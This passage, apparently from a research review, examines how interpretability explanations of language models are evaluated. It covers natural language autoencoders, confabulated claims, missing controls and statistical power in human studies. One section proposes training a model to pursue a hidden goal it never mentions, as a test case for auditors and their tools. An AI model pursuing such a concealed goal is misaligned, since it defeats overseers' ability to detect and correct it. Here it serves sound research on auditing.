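*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) separates two goals an explanation might achieve, which are identification, or picking out the activation it belongs to, and discrimination, or telling a true account of that activation from a false one. The experiment used a released natural language autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with the autoencoder's reconstructor as the judge. The reconstructor turned each candidate account into a vector and scored the account by how close that vector was to the real activation.

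The identification test was a swapped-label control. For each of 40 conversations, the judge compared the NLA's explanation with eight explanations of activations from other conversations, and the correct one scored higher in all 320 comparisons. Many evaluations would have included no further tests.

The discrimination test used explanations that another language model had rewritten so that one claim became false and nearly everything else stayed the same. In one case it changed only "trademark" to "copyright". The judge scored the original higher than the altered version only 60.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The 95% interval runs from 47.1% to 72.8%, based on 35 conversations, so the judge may have been no better than chance.

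The geometry explains why one false word makes so little difference. Even with the original explanation, the reconstruction misses the real activation by an angle of about 22 degrees. Changing one word moves the reconstruction by 1.6 degrees, in a direction almost at right angles to the existing error. If the directions are exactly at right angles, the new error *e* follows from

cos *e* = cos 22° × cos 1.6°

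which gives about 22.06 degrees. The false claim therefore adds only about 0.06 degrees to the error, and this is also what Denamganaï measured. An explanation of a different activation added 23.86 degrees. A light rewording that kept every claim true added 1.78, so the judge objected far more to a change of style than to a falsehood.

This experiment had no human participants. Denamganaï argues that the reconstructor is a generous stand-in for a person, because it was trained together with the verbaliser and sees the real activation. The result may be better read as a test of the reconstruction score. If the score hardly changes when a claim becomes false, a good score doesn't show that any individual claim is true, and a person who trusts an explanation because the reconstruction was accurate can't vouch for its individual claims either.

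Apart from any problem with the judge, the 60.2% could also be too low because the experiment assumes that the NLA's original explanation is true. If the original claim was false, which may have happened often, the experiment compares two false claims, and there is no reason for either to score higher.

### Useful explanations with invented details

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured how often NLA explanations contain claims that the original text doesn't support. They split each explanation into separate claims, then had a language-model judge compare each claim with the text the model had been reading and mark it as supported, contradicted or unsupported. In four NLAs that Anthropic released, between 76% and 93% of the claims were contradicted or unsupported. The highest figure was for Qwen2.5-7B,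 the model in Denamganaï's experiment.

The same explanations were very informative. When the judge saw only an explanation and ten possible continuations of the text, it picked the real one 96.6% to 99.0% of the time.

An explanation can be informative even when its details are wrong. In one example, the text gave Jonn Hart as the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then his last name as "Gellell", then his full name as Tracy Ellzell. Every name is wrong, but a reader still learns that the text is about someone's real name and roughly what the surname sounds like.

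Lek and colleagues then trained NLAs for three models themselves and tracked both properties during training. To measure usefulness, they paired texts that differ in one important respect, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and asked the judge who lent the book. They compared the probability the judge gave to the right answer when it had the explanation of the right text with the probability it gave when it had the explanation of the other text. Early in training, the first probability was typically two to three times the second. After a few hundred updates, it was three to eleven times the second, because the explanations now included details that a description of the topic would miss.

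Over the same period, reconstructions improved, but unsupported claims and bad writing became more common. The correlation between reconstruction quality and an index of unsupported claims and writing defects was 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90 for the three models. Two quantities that both rise during training will correlate even if neither causes the other, but the training method could plausibly link these two because it rewards any wording that helps the reconstructor, whether or not the wording is true.

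The researchers found that the usual reward also misses some true information. For a given explanation *z*, the best reconstruction the reconstructor can make has an expected error of

2 − 2‖*μ*(*z*)‖

where *μ*(*z*) is the average of all the activations that would produce this explanation, each scaled to length 1. Suppose an activation can point up, down, left or right with equal probability. An explanation that says "horizontal" rules out half of the possibilities. But left and right average to zero, just as all four directions do, so the error stays at 2 and the verbaliser gets no reward.

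Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation, and the reconstructor uses the explanation to remove the noise. The word "horizontal" is now useful because it helps the reconstructor distinguish left from up when the noisy copy lies between them. The table gives the share of claims that the text contradicts or doesn't support.

| Model | Anthropic's released NLA | Standard method, retrained | Flow-NLA |
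|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Flow-NLA was almost as good as the standard method at picking out the real continuation, with scores of 95.4% to 96.6%. It was less consistent at showing whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification, scoring 72.9 for Qwen against 82.7 for the released NLA. It reduced the problem of unsupported claims, but most of its claims still had no support in the text.

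However, an "unsupported" claim can still be true. If a model is planning to end a line on "rabbit" and an NLA reports the plan, the judge would find no support for it in the preceding text. This measure can't assess claims about what the model intends or suspects, which matter most for oversight. It can only show that NLAs are unreliable about facts that anyone can look up, which is a reason to be cautious about their other claims. A single language model also did all the judging, so its mistakes affect both the usefulness scores and the counts of unsupported claims.

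To allow for this unreliability, Anthropic's researchers look for themes that recur across explanations instead of relying on single claims, and confirm findings by other methods before fully trusting them, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. Someone who approves a model's behaviour because one explanation seems sensible has taken neither of these precautions.

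### Controls for each kind of claim

The statement that explanations make oversight possible can mean several different claims. Testing these claims requires different comparisons and different cases in which the right response is to object.

| Claim | Comparison | Cases where reviewers should object |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations help reviewers catch a system's mistakes | The recommendation alone, and an explanation swapped from another case with the same recommendation | Real mistakes by the system |
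| Readers can tell how a model reached its answer | Predictions by people who see the problem and answer but not the reasoning | Steps that look important but don't affect the answer |
| A description of an internal state is true | A reader who has only the conversation | Descriptions with one false claim |
| A tool helps auditors find hidden problems | Auditors with the same time and access but without the tool | Models with no hidden problem |

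The main difficulty in testing the first claim is getting enough mistakes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change in FA from 50% to 60%, a study needs roughly 390 wrong recommendations in each group. Palod and colleagues had about 100. If a system is wrong 5% of the time, each group needs 7,800 cases to include 390 mistakes, so researchers usually increase the share of mistakes. But frequent mistakes may make reviewers stricter than they would be at work. A compromise is to measure TA and FA in both a realistic sample and an enriched one, and to rely on the enriched sample only if the rates are similar.

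Testing the third claim requires a control in which people read only the conversation, because an explanation of an internal state may merely repeat what the conversation says. Denamganaï hasn't yet run this control, and the conversation could settle all the false claims in that experiment. A person who read it would have known it was about trademarks. To show that an NLA adds anything, researchers need facts about the model that they know but the conversation doesn't reveal. For example, they could train a model to pursue a particular goal without ever mentioning it. They could then test whether people choose the true goal over a similar false one more often with the NLA's explanations than with the conversation alone.

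A hidden goal of this kind could also be used to test the fourth claim, if auditors examine some models that have one and some that don't, without knowing which is which. Suppose auditors find the goal in 60% of the models that have one when they use the tool, and in 40% when they don't. If they report a hidden goal in 10% of the ordinary models either way, the tool has made them better at detecting hidden goals. If the tool also raises false reports from 10% to 23%, *d′* is about 1.0 with or without it, and the tool has only made the auditors more willing to report a hidden goal.

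## How often published studies include adequate controls

Estimating how often studies of explanations include a control requires knowing how many involve people at all. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) puts the share at 0.7%. The team spent three months with a professional librarian refining searches of Scopus, a large database of academic papers. They found 18,254 papers with phrases such as "explainable AI" or "interpretable machine learning" in the title or abstract. In 253 of these, "human" or "user" came just before a word such as "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". Three people scored each of the 253 papers. They set aside 16 as off topic and found that 128 of the other 237 had tested a method on people, which is 0.7% of the original 18,254.

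The 0.7% is a minimum, and the real share is probably much higher. It was calculated as if none of the other 18,001 papers had a human evaluation, but nobody scored those papers, and some almost certainly have one. An abstract that says "we ran a user study with 200 participants" would not pass the filter, because neither "study" nor "participants" is among its search terms. The total also includes papers for which a user study would make little sense, such as work that uses explanations to make scientific discoveries.

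Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7%. But two of the three smaller reviews they cite found higher rates. In one review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, one in five evaluated explanations with users. In another, 8 of 25 papers on explainable reinforcement learning did. The third found no empirical testing in 23 papers from a 2017 workshop. Leading conferences may differ from the rest of the field, so 20% isn't a reliable estimate for all 18,254 papers either. Reading a random sample of 200 unscored papers would give a much better estimate. If 20 of them had tested explanations with people, the estimated share would be about 10%, give or take four points.

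A paper also didn't need a control to be counted among the 128. Suh and colleagues write that many of the evaluations either asked "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?" or compared the explanation with a clearly worse one, such as one with grammatical errors. The yes-or-no question gives no false-acceptance rate, and comparison with an ungrammatical explanation gives one that is probably too low, because raters can reject that explanation for its grammar without checking whether it is true. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't report how many people took part.

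### What 100 participants can detect

Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, reviewed only research that involved people. In searches that ended in January 2024, they found 100 articles with 121 user studies of systems such as recommenders and medical assistants. The studies had between 3 and 680 participants, with a mean of 95, and 81 of them had fewer than 100. Some of the small studies were interviews, which don't need large samples, but about half of the 121 included an experiment. The review classifies measures into six kinds, of which five are subjective and only one records what people do.

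Suppose an experiment has 100 participants, slightly more than this average, and shows half of them a real explanation and the other half a placebo. The smallest difference it has an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, is

*δ* = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/*n*) = 2.8 × √(2/50) = 0.56

where *n* is the number of people in each group and *δ* is the difference between the average ratings, divided by the standard deviation of individual ratings. If people answer yes or no instead, the experiment can detect a gap such as 50% approval against 77%.

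The difference between ratings of faithful explanations and controls can be small. In the age-guessing experiment by Chu and colleagues, participants rated faithful heatmaps 0.66 points higher than random ones and 0.32 points higher than faulty ones on a seven-point scale. If we guess that individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5, an experiment with 50 people per group would have about a 60% chance of detecting the difference between faithful and random heatmaps. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between faithful and faulty ones would require about 345 people per group, or 690 in total, which is more than any of the 121 studies had.

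A study of ordinary size that finds no difference between a placebo and a real explanation is weak evidence that the two work equally well. If 70% of people in each group of 50 approved, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from −18 to +18 percentage points.

Researchers can detect smaller differences without recruiting more people by having everyone rate both kinds of explanation. If all 100 people do this, and the two sets of ratings have a correlation of 0.5, the detectable difference falls from 0.56 to 0.28. Comparing each person's two ratings removes much of the variation that comes from some people being more generous than others.

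### Human evaluations of neuron and feature descriptions

Feldhus and Kopf list the measures that 20 studies used to evaluate descriptions of neurons, features and other model components. In twelve, a language model made predictions from the description, usually about where the component would activate. Only seven used human evaluation. Feldhus and Kopf suggest that researchers avoid it because it is expensive and difficult, and because the field has mostly produced explanations for experts who are debugging models. Their list omits some human evaluations, such as the ratings that Marks and colleagues collected.

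One advantage of preferring automated tests is that a description can easily score poorly on them. Feldhus and Kopf note that only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons OpenAI described in 2023 scored at least 0.8 out of 1 on the original prediction test.

The three reviews can't show how common adequate controls are, because none of them counts studies with a placebo, random-label or swapped-label condition. Suh and colleagues recorded only whether a paper tested people, Zhang and colleagues' codebook has no entry for the comparison condition, and Feldhus and Kopf classify studies by what they measured.

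Individual studies can at least show what researchers do in practice. Five of the seven with human evaluation are:

- Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, compared five prompts for getting a language model to describe neurons.
- Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, compared neurons with SAE features.
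- Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, described attention heads, the components of a language model that carry information from one word to another.
- *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) introduced a method that gives each neuron or feature five descriptions instead of one.
- Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, described features by their effect on the model's output as well as by what activates them.

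The table is a small, non-random sample, so it gives no rate for the field as a whole.

| Study | Raters | Task | Wrong answers to reject | Blinding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues | 5 of the authors | Rate five descriptions of a neuron from 1 to 5 and pick the best | None | Raters didn't know which prompt produced which description |
| Li and colleagues | 3 people | Rate the readability of neurons and features from 1 to 5 | None in the main text | Raters didn't know which method each came from |
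| Elhelo and Geva | 5 graduate students | Judge whether GPT-4o correctly recognised a pattern, and how well it described it | None added, but some heads had no visible pattern | Raters saw GPT-4o's answer |
| *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* | 1 of the authors | Write labels for six cases and rate how varied they are | None | The rater didn't see the model's descriptions |
| Gur-Arieh and colleagues, matching task | 3 graduate students | Choose which of three sets of texts matches a description | Two sets, from randomly chosen features | The task hides the answer |
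| Gur-Arieh and colleagues, rating task | 6 graduate students | Rate descriptions from three methods | None | Not stated |

Only the matching task included deliberately wrong options, and guessing would be right a third of the time. But the wrong sets came from randomly chosen features, which made the test easy, much like a random swap of labels. The researchers used the task to check whether a language model could replace human judges. They report that the model did better than the students but don't give the students' accuracy.

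Elhelo and Geva's study gave students a different way to reject an explanation. For each of 272 heads, the students looked at 30 words and the words the head associated with each. They counted a pattern as real only if it was apparent in at least 20 of the 30. In 80% of cases, GPT-4o was right about whether there was a pattern. In 87% of its failures, or about 47 heads (17% of the 272), it described a pattern that the students couldn't see. The students were evidently willing to disagree with GPT-4o even when they could see its answer. The study can't show how often they would have accepted a made-up pattern.

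The study by Li and colleagues also provides some evidence against indiscriminate approval. Its three raters largely agreed about which neurons and features were more readable, with rank correlations between 0.72 and 0.81. Raters who liked everything would not have agreed so well. However, the raters could agree on the order and still all be too generous.

### What a missing control leaves open

A missing control doesn't show that an explanation is wrong. By the approval equation, a method could get 76% approval with descriptions that are all correct, if raters reject 24% of correct descriptions, or all wrong, if raters approve 76% of incorrect ones.

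A claim tested without a control needs other evidence, which may be good. In a separate part of their study, Elhelo and Geva identified heads that perform particular operations, such as going from a country to its capital. Switching off the 75 heads they had identified for capitals in one model cut its accuracy on capitals from 97% to zero, while switching off randomly chosen heads instead reduced it only to 95%. This result has a proper control and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of a description, but it doesn't confirm the descriptions that GPT-4o wrote for other heads.

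If raters in an uncontrolled study lean towards yes, their rejections are more credible than their approvals. The students rejected GPT-4o's pattern for 17% of heads, a figure that is more likely to be too low than too high.

### Comparisons between methods

Generosity distorts results less when the same people rate several methods without knowing which is which, because it tends to raise all the scores. For example, Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues compared OpenAI's original prompt, which lists every word with its activation, with four simpler prompts of their own. Five of the authors each rated descriptions of 48 neurons. When GPT-3.5 wrote the descriptions, the original prompt averaged 3.49 out of 5 and the best new prompt averaged 4.31. The raters had a reason to prefer their own prompts, but they didn't know which descriptions came from them, so a habit of giving high marks can't explain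 the difference.

When GPT-4 wrote the descriptions, all five prompts got average ratings between 4.27 and 4.40. Raters also had to pick the best of the five descriptions, and each prompt won between 18% and 22% of the time, close to the 20% expected if the prompts were equally good. Generous raters could have hidden a real difference in the averages by giving almost everything a 4 or a 5, but the forced-choice results make it more likely that the prompts differed little.

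None of this shows that GPT-4's descriptions deserved 4.3 out of 5. The researchers also had a language model predict each neuron's activations from its description. For neurons selected the same way as in the human study, the predictions had an average correlation of only about 0.22 with the real activations. The predictor was a version of GPT-3.5, so a stronger model might have done better with the same descriptions. But Huang and colleagues also found high error rates when they tested OpenAI's descriptions of neurons in this network more strictly.

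Ratings can rise without any improvement in prediction. With the original prompt, GPT-4's descriptions had a higher rating than GPT-3.5's (4.37 against 3.49) but a slightly lower prediction score (0.228 against 0.242). This isn't a fair comparison of the two models, because raters didn't compare their descriptions side by side and the prediction scores came from different samples of neurons. GPT-4 also had the higher prediction score on neurons chosen entirely at random. Still, the mismatch between ratings and prediction scores is a reason not to compare average ratings from separate experiments, especially when they come from different papers with different raters.

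A comparison within one experiment can also fail if the conditions favor one method. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suspect this happened in their rating task. One method based its descriptions on the texts that most activate a feature, and the raters used the same data to judge what activates the feature. That could have given this method an advantage over one that never used those texts.

Another problem is giving one method more attempts than the other. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* includes an automated test of neuron descriptions, scored by AUC. PRISM writes five descriptions for each neuron, and for neurons in GPT-2 XL the best of the five scored 0.85 on average, while an older method that writes only one scored 0.64. When the researchers replaced the five descriptions with ones from other neurons, the best still scored 0.65, about the same as the older method. The drop from 0.85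 to 0.65 shows that PRISM's descriptions contain information about their own neurons. But PRISM's lead over the older method comes largely from counting only the best of the five, because its original descriptions averaged just 0.65.

Even a fair comparison can make a difference look smaller than it is. Li and colleagues found that SAE features scored higher than neurons on every measure, but the gap was smaller in the human ratings than in the other readability measures. Raters mostly gave scores from 2 to 4 and hardly ever used 1 or 5, so the direction of the difference is more trustworthy than its size.

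A study that compares descriptions can also test their absolute quality with little extra work. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues could have added a sixth description, taken from another neuron, to each set of five. That would have required 20% more ratings, and readers could have compared the 4.3 with the score the same people gave to a wrong description.
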